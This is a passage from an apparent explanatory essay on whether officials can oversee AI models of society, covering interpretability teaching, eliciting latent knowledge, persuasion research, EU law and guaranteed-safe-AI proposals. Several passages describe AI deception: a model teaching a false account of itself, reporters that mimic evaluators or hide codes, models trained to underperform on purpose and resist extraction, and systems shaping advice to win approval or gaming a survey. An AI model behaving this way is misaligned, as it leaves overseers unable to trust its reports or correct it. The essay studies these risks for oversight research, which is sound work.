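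People can also change what they are studying by learning about it. If traders learn that a pattern comes before a price rise, they will buy earlier and the pattern may disappear. A chess concept may surprise fewer opponents once it becomes popular, but the rules of chess stay the same.

It also helped that the students were some of the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues recruited them because they expected that only experts near the limits of human knowledge could go beyond it. Chess ratings made such people easy to identify. Some forecasters have good records on particular kinds of question, but nobody has a comparable rating for understanding society as a whole.

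### Inventing words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they were learning, but officials would need a name for a model's concept in order to discuss it. John Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing human languages don't have enough words for this. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises two papers they published in 2025 on *neologism learning*, which adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains the model to use it.

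A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a list for a new word and adjust only those numbers until the word makes the model give answers like those in a set of examples. They can then ask the model what the word means. To check the model's description, they substitute it for the new word and see whether the model behaves the same way, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*.

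In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, and the model replied with a few clipped words, so the suggestion was not the mistake it had seemed to be. The same request also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*.

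A description can pass plug-in evaluation without helping a person understand the concept, so descriptions intended for people need to be tested on people. In the example, "lack" passes because it has the right effect on the model, but a person told that the concept meant "lack" would learn nothing useful.

The researchers also already understood the concept in this experiment, since they had chosen the short answers themselves. To use the method on a learned model of society, they could collect cases where an unexplained representation was active and train a word on them. The model might then describe what the word means, or at least let people ask whether it applies to new cases. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't yet know under what conditions a model can describe a word it has learned this way. Concepts less closely tied to wording may be harder.

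### A model as a teacher

Besides providing examples and a name, a human teacher would find out what the student already knew and change the lesson when he got stuck. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to teach people about the models in this way. In *agentic interpretability*, the model works out what the user knows over a long conversation and uses this to help the user understand the model better.

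Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slower manoeuvres, AlphaZero could set puzzles slightly beyond her ability, name a new concept and answer her questions about it. Similarly, a model of society could ask an official to predict its forecast for an invented town, find out which consideration she had missed, and choose the next town accordingly. Both examples are hypothetical proposals.

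The approach depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could teach an official a false account of itself, and her growing confidence in that account would make matters worse. Kim and colleagues accept that methods which inspect a model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, since a deceptive model might struggle to keep its answers consistent with what the changes reveal. Researchers would first have to test this on models with a planted deception, as in the practice audit of Haiku.

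### How to tell whether someone has learned

After an official talks with a model, how well she predicts what it will do in new cases is a better test of her understanding than her own feeling that she understands it. The same is true of written explanations. The completeness formula can express the result, with her error before the conversation as the baseline. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the best achievable error is zero.

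Suppose she predicts the model's forecasts for 50 new towns. Her average squared error is 100 before the lesson and 36 after it, so she has captured (100 − 36) ÷ (100 − 0) = 64 per cent of what she was missing. Some of that gain may come from practice. If people who spent the same time talking to the model about something else cut their error from 100 to 81, they captured 19 per cent, so the lesson itself accounts for about 45 percentage points of her gain.

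She might still have learned a shortcut. In the earlier example of the digital identity card, distrust lowered sign-up sharply when the ministry handled registration but only slightly when post offices did. Someone who had learned only that "distrust lowers sign-up" would do well on a test in which the ministry always handled registration. So the test needs cases where the shortcut and the full explanation lead to different predictions, such as a very distrustful town where post offices handle registration.

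Harder questions can test whether she knows how the model reaches its forecasts. Researchers could ask her how the forecasts would change if they suppressed the model's representation of distrust, then suppress it and check her answer. Someone who had only learned to imitate the model's usual forecasts would have little basis for predicting the change.

As with any other explanation, someone other than the model has to choose the test cases after it has finished explaining, and the learner should answer without the model's help.

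Teaching by conversation is harder to evaluate than a fixed explanation because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Kim and colleagues note that this makes experiments hard to control or repeat. They suggest using language models in place of human learners where appropriate, which would be much cheaper. But the word "lack" had a meaning for two language models that it doesn't have for people, so a model could pass a test after a lesson that would teach a person nothing.

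### From one concept to a whole model

These cases are good evidence that people can learn some of what a model knows about a narrow domain. Orgad and colleagues list the chess study among the interpretability projects that proposed a specific use and demonstrated it. But like the textbook ideas about unintended effects, these cases are a biased sample, since researchers chose the chess concepts partly because another machine could learn them. We can't use them to estimate what share of a large model's knowledge people could learn.

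The number of concepts may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a model of society used 10,000 unfamiliar concepts and each took four hours to learn. One person would need about 20 years of full-time work to learn them all, but 200 specialists could divide them up and finish in five weeks.

Knowing a model's concepts would be enough only if people also knew how the concepts interact. Decomposing a model into features faces the same difficulty. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each plan, though they note that a plan may involve several. A forecast about a pension reform might depend on dozens.

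Researchers could measure how much this matters in a model much smaller than a superhuman one. They could teach a team the model's concepts a few at a time, ask the team to predict the model's forecasts after each stage, and record what share of the model's behaviour the team could predict. If the share kept rising towards 100 per cent, teaching more concepts would be worth the effort. If it stalled at 60 per cent after the team had learned every concept, the missing knowledge would probably be in how the concepts combine.

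## How much must an overseer understand?

Even a well-taught team would probably understand only part of a rich model of society. In the argument for concern, that counts as a failure, because the fourth premise is that oversight requires understanding the model. Whether that premise is true depends on what the overseer has to do.

Suppose a city is short of homes, and an AI system recommends letting owners build six-storey blocks near every tram stop. Using its learned model of society, it forecasts that in five years rents will be 6 per cent lower than without the plan, and that few tenants will have to leave the city. The housing director has to approve or reject the plan. She has five tasks, which need different degrees of understanding.

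| Task | Question in this case | What she needs to understand about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the forecast | Will rents fall? | For familiar forecasts, how often it is wrong; for an untried policy, its main factors and how it combines them |
| Find the value choices | Whose losses count, and how much? | Which outcomes the ranking of policies includes, and their weights |
| Detect manipulation | Did the system shape its advice to win her approval? | Whether its predictions about her affect what it tells her |
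| Contest the decision | Why this street? | The main factors, and which changes in the facts would alter the result |
| Stop the policy | Can the city halt it in time? | Almost nothing |

None of these tasks requires her to understand the model as a whole, although judging a policy unlike anything tried before comes close.

The value choices may be easier to find than the reasons for the forecast. Suppose the tram-stop plan would save tenants €12 million and force 500 households to move, while a milder plan would save them €8 million and force 100 to move. The first plan saves €4 million more but forces 400 more households to move, so it ranks higher only if each forced move counts as a loss of less than €10,000. The director can find that number and argue about it without knowing how the model predicted the moves. She would have more trouble noticing that the forecast left out lodgers without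 a written lease, since the ranking wouldn't show that they were missing.

To stop the policy, the overseer needs legal power over building permits, but she doesn't need to know anything about the model. However, she has to notice the problem first, and tenants can't get back a building that the owner has already demolished.

### When a track record is enough

People rely on many things they can't explain because those things have worked before. If the system also forecasts next month's rents in each of the city's 25 districts, it makes 300 forecasts a year. The director hardly needs interpretability for this job, because she can compare every forecast with what happened. If all 300 were within a percentage point, she could rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, though in practice she would need more than 300 because rents in neighbouring districts move together.

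The five-year forecast is different. Even if 20 similar cities had followed the system's advice without regretting it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Collecting those 20 cases would take at least five years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. If the failure she fears is a local housing market collapse, which might happen once in 50 years, the record will contain few examples or none.

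She might hope that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on information they can check would also supply it correctly. Shah's example is a system that learns to predict what happens in a day and turns out to predict a month as well. All other information is *inaccessible*. The city could test whether accuracy at one month carries over to one year, but it would have to wait to find out whether it carries over to five years.

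Some information stays inaccessible to an overseer however long she waits. Christiano's standard example is what a person is thinking, as opposed to what they will say. A model might predict every word of a tenant's interview by representing the tenant's thoughts, but researchers could check only the words against reality. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* compares this to astronomy. People who had machine learning but not Newton's mechanics could train a network to predict very accurately where the planets will appear, and still not learn the laws of motion from it.

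### A reporter that says what she would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem, usually shortened to ELK, of getting a model to report what it represents about the world, including facts that its ordinary predictions don't reveal. The paper's example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI would correctly predict that the camera would still show a diamond, and to do so it would have to represent the tampering.

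The city's survey can be misleading in the same way as the camera. Each year the city asks residents about rent and hardship, and the system has learned to predict the results. Families who can no longer afford the city move away and stop answering the survey, so reported hardship can fall because they left. To predict that fall, the model has to represent the departures somehow. If the system searches for policies with good predicted survey results, it may choose one that improves them by driving poor families out.

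The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions in English. Engineers could train it on past policies for which officials know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents. A *human simulator* predicts what an official would conclude from the available evidence and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question "Did the policy drive poor tenants out?"

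| What happened | What officials can see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few left | Stable survey, stable school rolls | No | No |
| Many left | Falling school rolls | Yes | Yes |
| Many left | Improved survey, and no other records | Yes | No |

The training examples come from the first two rows because officials know the right answer only in those cases. Both reporters score perfectly on these examples, so the scores don't favour the translator. If the officials had mislabelled 20 of 1,000 past cases, the scores would favour the simulator, which would match all 1,000 labels while the translator matched only 980.

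With an honest reporter, the director would need to understand much less. If it answered "yes", she could reject the policy without learning how the model reached that conclusion. Christiano and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to plain questions about concrete facts, where a wrong answer would be clearly wrong.

The translator is harder to obtain if the model uses unfamiliar concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from "alien principles about memes and sociology" that never refer to what individual people want or believe. A translator would have to construct "a family that had to leave" out of parts that don't resemble families. A simulator would need only a model of the official, which might be much simpler.

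### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail. This standard is deliberately harsh, so a remedy that fails it might still work on most real systems.

Some remedies improve the training examples. One official could design policies with a hidden harm and label them truthfully, while giving the reporter only the evidence that would fool her colleagues. A reporter that imitates an ordinary official would make mistakes on these examples. But a reporter that imitates an official who checks for every trick a person could invent would label them correctly, and would still fail to report a harm that works through something no official knows about.

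The officials could also learn from AI assistants before labeling anything. But building an assistant able to explain all the patterns the model has learned might take far more computing power than building the model, because training can find patterns that predict well without producing anything a person could follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a hypothetical system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

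A more speculative idea, *imitative generalization*, is to search for the changes to people's beliefs that would let them predict best, and have them adopt those changes. But the beliefs that predict best might contain nothing that corresponds to a tenant or a home, and then the officials could no longer answer the question.

Other remedies penalise features that a simulator is likely to have. Simulating an official seems complicated, so engineers could favour simple reporters. But translation can get more complicated as the model grows, while the official stays the same, so for a large enough model the simulator may be simpler than the translator. Engineers could instead limit the reporter's computing time. A similar objection applies, but Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising because a translator can reuse work the model has already done.

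They also suggest favouring reporters that use early steps of the model's calculation. The translator can answer once the model has predicted that families will leave, while the simulator seems to need the predicted survey, which comes last. But suppose the policy includes a rule that removes former tenants from the survey's address list. Before predicting whether any families will leave, the model might infer from that rule that officials will never learn of any departures. A reporter could answer "no" at that early step, and the answer might be wrong.

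Checking answers against one another may help more. The director's staff could ask about two almost identical cities, only one of which keeps good school records. If the reporter mentions displaced families only in the city whose records would reveal them, it is probably simulating an official. But a reporter could instead learn to keep its answers consistent, which might be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive.

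In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. Several winners proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some other task, since true answers should be useful. The center replied that a reporter could pass information to the second AI in a hidden code, for example in how it answers questions that officials can't settle.

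Another winning proposal relied on continuity. Suppose each policy in a series drives out the same number of families, but the survey catches slightly fewer of them each time. A translator's answers would barely change, but a simulator's would switch from "yes" to "no" once the evidence became too faint for an official to notice. Engineers could penalise such jumps, but it is hard to decide when two situations are close. If the model stores facts in something like sentences, adding "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents.

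### What later work has added

Experiments have since given the director some grounds for optimism about current models. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which Mallen and others trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name Bob appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. However, the researchers knew the correct answers and had planted the errors themselves.

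*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform robustly well may produce one that simulates its evaluators, even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. So careful labelling alone can't guarantee an honest system. The result doesn't rule out strategies that favour honest systems on other grounds, which might include what researchers find inside them.

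*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. In the housing case, some answers would carry the label "judged by a clerk with the survey" and others "judged by a team with tax and school records". After training, the director would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model extended the pattern correctly, it would report facts that no real evaluator had seen. But it might instead answer as a very well-informed official would, which is the thorough simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

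Researchers need difficult test cases to find out which of these happens. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to perform badly on purpose when they judge that the overseer doesn't know the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. The models also had to retain the knowledge and resist attempts to extract it. They report that their strongest model resists much better than earlier ones. This makes it a better test, but it also shows that developers can train a model to withhold what it knows and to resist attempts to extract it.

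Even a perfect translator can report only what the model represents. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases in which a predictor would answer that the diamond is safe regardless of where it was, even though the plan contained enough information to work out its location. In the city, a model can predict a survey of current residents without representing whether the families who left found homes elsewhere, so there may be no latent knowledge to elicit if the director asks about them.

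### Why 99 per cent accuracy can mislead

The director might prefer a surrogate, a simpler model that she can read and that imitates the large one. By Rao's theorem, a much simpler surrogate must be wrong somewhere, but she may find a small error rate acceptable.

Suppose the system scores 1,000 housing policies for overall benefit. The surrogate gives the same score as the full model for 990 of them, and the highest of those scores is 10. It gives the other ten policies a score of 15, when the full model gives them 2. The surrogate is 99 per cent accurate, and its average error is only 0.13 points. But if the director asks it for the ten best policies, she gets the ten it scored wrongly. If she adopts one, she gets a policy that the full model scores at 2, when she could have had one it scores at 10.

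The errors reach the top because she selects for high scores, and a policy can score high because the surrogate greatly overestimates it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If the surrogate had scored the same ten policies at zero, its accuracy would still have been 99 per cent, and she would have lost nothing.

If her staff compared the surrogate with the full model on 50 policies chosen at random, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the ten errors. Comparing the two on the ten policies with the highest scores would reveal all of them. Overseers therefore need to test an explanation's accuracy on the cases it leads people to choose, rather than rely on an average over all cases.

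That check works because running the full model is quick. The full model may overestimate some policies too, and a search through thousands of options will tend to select those. To find these errors, the city has to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, which takes five years per policy. It would be safer to start with a few tram stops, and to prefer a policy that several independently built models rate highly.

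### The overseer is part of the model

A model of society predicts people's behaviour, including the housing director's. It may predict which arguments will persuade her, while she has no comparable way to predict the model's behaviour. Horvitz and West drew attention to this asymmetry of understanding in *Science* in June 2026.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI's persuasive ability. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters, who chose the topics and researched them in advance, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI moved it 4.6 points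 more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

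Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That later decline may not help much if the director signs the approval the same afternoon.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI could persuade human auditors, but they didn't test it. Their participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An official, by contrast, has colleagues, records and usually several weeks. Her office could also use the finding about length by requiring the system to present its argument in a dozen written claims and having somebody who hasn't talked to it check each one.

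The system could manipulate her without having a hidden motive. If it drafts several explanations and submits the one with the highest predicted chance of approval, it will favour drafts that leave out whatever would worry her. Her staff could test for this by running the system with the same facts about the city and the same official goals, but different descriptions of the person deciding. In one version she used to run a tenants' charity, and in another she worked for a builder. The system might reasonably choose different examples for each reader, but the forecast number of displaced families should stay the same. If it changes, the description of the reader is affecting the forecast. If it stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the description has no effect, because a capable model might recognise the test.

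### Explanations that change what they explain

Everyone else in the city can read the forecast too. Hacking's looping effect, in which people respond to the categories others put them in, has a close relative in forecasting, where people respond to predictions about themselves. Imagine that rents would fall by 9 per cent if nobody published a forecast. If the city does publish one, some builders expect lower rents and cancel projects, which reduces the fall by half a point for every point in the forecast:

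actual fall = 9 − 0.5 × published fall

If the city publishes a forecast that rents will fall by 9 per cent, they fall by only 4.5 per cent. If it publishes a forecast of 6 per cent, they fall by 6 per cent, and the forecast comes true. A system that accounts for how people react to its forecasts can therefore still be accurate. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that election forecasters could in principle find such a prediction, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about economic forecasts that year.

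A harder problem arises when two different forecasts would each come true. Suppose landlords in a run-down district repair their buildings only if they expect to find tenants. If the system forecasts that 5 per cent of flats will stand empty, landlords make repairs and 5 per cent stand empty. If it forecasts 30 per cent, they don't make repairs and 30 per cent stand empty. The system's track record will be perfect whichever forecast it publishes. Choosing between them is a policy decision, and the director will miss it unless someone asks the system what would have happened under a different forecast.

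Publishing the reasons can have the same effect. If the explanation is that rents will fall because land near tram stops is cheap, the owners of that land may raise their prices, and the explanation will no longer be true. Keeping the reasons secret permanently would protect the forecast, but most residents couldn't challenge it. The city could instead show the explanation to independent auditors first, then ask the system to forecast again on the assumption that everyone has read it.

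### Markets and bureaucracies

Societies already depend on systems that nobody fully understands. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) argues that markets and bureaucracies resemble machine learning because they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on forms, and find patterns in them. People widely accept that stock markets are opaque and unpredictable, and Danzig points out that we wouldn't need markets if they were predictable.

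He recommends treating an evolving AI system more like a junior official than an ordinary machine, which engineers test before use. Organisations train and certify their officials, put them on probation, audit their work, and promote or remove them. The housing director could similarly let the system advise on one district for two years, have auditors compare its forecasts with tax and school records, and extend its role only if the results were good.

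For ordinary decisions, this is a good reason to doubt the fourth premise. Councillors govern their planning department without knowing how each planner reached a recommendation.

The comparison has limits. One, which Danzig acknowledges, is that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, while AI is spreading and operating too fast to leave much time for reflection. Another is that officials are people. They share most of their concepts with whoever questions them, they can fear dismissal, and one of them may warn the press if the department is hiding something. Their mistakes also vary. Different planners in 50 cities will probably not all misjudge the same policy in the same year, but copies of one model used in all 50 might.

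People have not always governed markets well, either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had disclosures, audits and legal powers, and most of them still missed how the banks' risks were connected. Controlling markets without understanding them worked tolerably until conditions changed, which is also when the director would most need to know how her model combines its factors.

### What EU law requires

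Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers don't have to understand the whole model, but as far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too readily, and be able to override or stop the system.

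These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's ban on AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm has applied since February 2025.

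Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Since the right depends on the list of high-risk uses, it probably has little practical effect until the rules for those uses apply.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since May 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect individuals, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal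 data would have changed the result. That is close to what a tenant needs to contest a decision, and a company could supply it by rerunning the model with changed inputs, without understanding how the model works internally.

Most of this may not apply to the tram-stop plan. A system that decides who receives housing assistance is on the Act's list, but one that recommends building rules for a whole city probably isn't. It also makes no automated decision about any particular tenant. A tenant who loses her home to the plan would have to rely on ordinary planning and administrative law. Under that law, the council usually has to give its own reasons, and a court is unlikely to accept the system's recommendation as a sufficient reason. The director would need to know the main factors behind the plan and defend them with evidence that doesn't come from the model.

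## Could a powerful model of society be built to be readable?

The city could defend its plan more easily if people could read the model behind it. Several research groups want to build models that are readable from the start and keep the predictive power of machine learning. Nobody has yet built a readable model of a whole society that predicts better than people do, so most of what follows concerns plans and small demonstrations.

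### A model that experts audit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests putting a three-part check between an AI system and the world. A *world model* calculates what could happen if the system's proposal went ahead, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the proposal meets the specification, or at least puts a limit on the chance that it won't. The system making the proposal can stay unreadable, but people have to be able to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to read it.

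Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, as are most learned models of society. At level 2, a trained system generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to established scientific models. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics, and level 5 requires safety in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody could apply the strictest standard to social phenomena, so level 3 is probably the highest achievable level for a city.

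One way to build a readable model of society is to have a language model write it as a computer program. An expert could then find the line that sets how likely a landlord is to sell when rents fall, and change it, as a critic of Forrester could change his pollution rule. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that making such programs accurate would be one of the main difficulties.

They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose using *nondeterminism*, where the model lists everything people might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to check the proposal against every possibility.

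Suppose the tram-stop plan affects 2,000 rented homes, and the specification allows at most 300 households to lose theirs. The model gives only a range for the share of leases that landlords will end, but that is enough to check the plan without predicting what any landlord will do. The range is 5 to 20 per cent, or 100 to 400 households, so the plan fails because the worst case is over the limit. If the city adds a rule that landlords may end no more than 15 per cent of the leases, the worst case is 300 households and the plan passes.

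The guarantee covers only figures within the assumed range. If 20 per cent was the highest figure in past records, a plan that passed could still fail in a worse year. If the city allows for anything up to 100 per cent to be safe, the verifier will reject almost every plan, including good ones.

### Can anyone write an adequate model of society?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that even physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of written rules, and that a verifier would also need very detailed data about the starting situation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Both objections seem even stronger for society, where people can change their behaviour once they learn what the model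 predicts.

A co-author of the original proposal replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The model can also leave out whatever doesn't matter for the task. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot became good enough to beat most human players. If events depart from the model, a monitor can hand control to a more cautious backup system.

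This works well for some social tasks. Suppose a city wants to guarantee that an AI system never stops a family's housing benefit without 30 days' notice. The verifier needs a model of the payment system and the calendar, but not of the family or the housing market. Many protections people want from a government are limits on what officials do, and a verifier can check those limits without predicting society.

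A promise that rents will fall is different, because keeping it depends on what thousands of people decide. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a model of human psychology certain to include everything people might do. For a persuasive AI, the model would have to include every way it might influence someone.

Shorter promises are easier to keep. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that might be wrong at each step:

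chance that the guarantee holds ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Here ε is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps. If ε is 1 per cent a month, the chance that a three-month guarantee holds is at least 97 per cent, but for a five-year guarantee that minimum falls to 55 per cent. The city would also need evidence for the 1 per cent, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies again.

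Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That is plausible, but the accurate model could be the AI's own, which might be unreadable.

### What the programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled a plan to train specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works correctly.

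In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann says the £18 million set aside for training will go to tools for writing and checking formal models. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American military programme set a good precedent. Its software, which had proofs of correctness, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it ran on a crewed helicopter. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help write such proofs for widely used software and hardware.

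Macroeconomics appears in the thesis only as a possible later application. Ammann says that checking in such fields may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". It is useful to know that an economic model doesn't contradict itself, but such a model can still predict the wrong inflation rate. The programme is due to end in 2027, and its focus has so far moved away from society towards software.

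### Searching for hypotheses that people can use

Imitative generalisation requires less work from experts because an AI finds the readable model. Paul Christiano came up with the idea, and he and his colleagues considered it as a remedy for ELK. Beth Barnes explained it in a 2021 post, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She starts from the problem behind ELK, that a model may know more than its overseers, who can only mark the answers they can work out themselves.

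Suppose every tax rise in a country's records happened during a recession, and household spending fell each time. A network trained on these records might learn that tax rises reduce spending or that recessions do, and the records can't show which is right. The two explanations predict different outcomes when the government raises taxes in a boom. An economist has reasons beyond the records to find one explanation more plausible, and imitative generalisation is a way of using that judgement.

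An AI searches for a set of written hypotheses, z, that scores well on two counts:

score = log P(z) + the sum, over past cases, of log P(what happened | the case, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the hypotheses, and the second measures how well people predict past cases using them. Once the search has found the best z, people use it to answer new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers so that it can answer many more questions. These hypotheses are supposed to produce the answers, unlike an explanation that an AI writes alongside its forecast.

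Requiring a model to be readable can make its predictions worse. In a small example, a readable hypothesis and an unreadable network are each used to predict 100 past votes on whether a town would accept a new housing estate. The readable hypothesis is that towns accept when most residents rent. People who use it are 80 per cent confident each time and are right 80 times. The network is 90 per cent confident each time and is right 90 times. The penalty for each vote is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual result, so lower totals are better.

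| Method | Correct votes | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| People using the readable hypothesis | 80 | 72 |
| The unreadable network making its own predictions | 90 | 47 |
| People given the network's weights to read | about 50 | 100 |

If the city chose purely on accuracy, it would choose the network. To offset the 25-point difference, people would have to find the readable hypothesis about 40 million times more plausible than the network. With 1,000 votes in the same proportions, the difference would be about 250 points, and no reasonable preference could outweigh that. Imitative generalisation avoids this outcome because it scores each hypothesis by how well people can predict votes using it. People can't predict votes from a list of weights, so the city chooses the readable hypothesis and accepts ten more mistakes in every 100 votes.

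A longer set of hypotheses might recover some of those ten. But for a whole society the set might fill a library, and people would struggle to judge how plausible it was. People are bad at putting probabilities on even simple claims, and because claims about society interact, people couldn't judge each one separately and combine the results. AI assistants could help, but the overseer would then have to trust them. A search that rewards plausibility might also find hypotheses that are merely persuasive.

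The network that imitates people's answers may also use knowledge that isn't in the written hypotheses. A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives two conditions under which the method might be safe, one of which is that something like ELK works and engineers can restrict the network to the readable knowledge. That would require solving the problem of the honest reporter first. Imitative generalisation remains a proposal, and nobody has shown that it works for a subject as large as society.

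### Compressing the world into a program

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious search for a world model that has no goals of its own, is written in a language such as Python, and is organised so that readers can find their way around it. Reading it would be like studying a huge computer program while learning new physics from a textbook. That would be hard, but people know how to do both.

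The method is compression. Suppose a region has 25 districts, and storing each district's monthly unemployment rate takes 8 bits, or 200 bits in all. If the districts usually rise and fall together, a program could store one regional rate in 8 bits and each district's small difference from it in 2 bits, for a total of 58 bits. The regional rate is a useful concept that nobody had to supply. The agenda's argument, which relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that compressing enough data about the world would produce many such concepts, arranged in levels.

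If the best concepts turned out to be unfamiliar, the program would have to define them, and the shortest definitions would build on simpler concepts. A reader could trace an unfamiliar term back to ordinary Python and then work forward. A neural network would make any definition long, because the definition would have to include every weight.

That argument depends on the world having short definitions. Even if it does, the shortest program may be hard to follow, since programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce some of the least readable code. The agenda treats this as an annoyance that practical work can fix. The method could also only approximate the shortest program.

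The agenda divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn a high-level concept from many examples of its parts, and the agenda's author considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise the same concept in different data, such as "selection pressure" in both evolution and business. The author has an idea of how this might work but no formal account. The third is to sort raw data into suitable examples, and work on this has barely begun.

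One commenter said the plan would require a revolution in *program induction*, the search for programs that explain data. Another doubted that a model without goals could select what to study, because there are endless facts to learn about even something as trivial as wrinkled shirts. The author replied that people could choose the data.

A third objection matters most for a model of society. A detailed model of a world full of people has to include models of people, and a commenter worried that a simulated person or AI might suspect it was in a simulation and act on that. The author took this seriously and suggested leaving agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology or physics, but a model of society needs data about agents.

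### Do people understand their own concepts?

The agenda cites the human mind as evidence that a powerful world model can be readable. People have a rich model of the world and can reason about what is in it.

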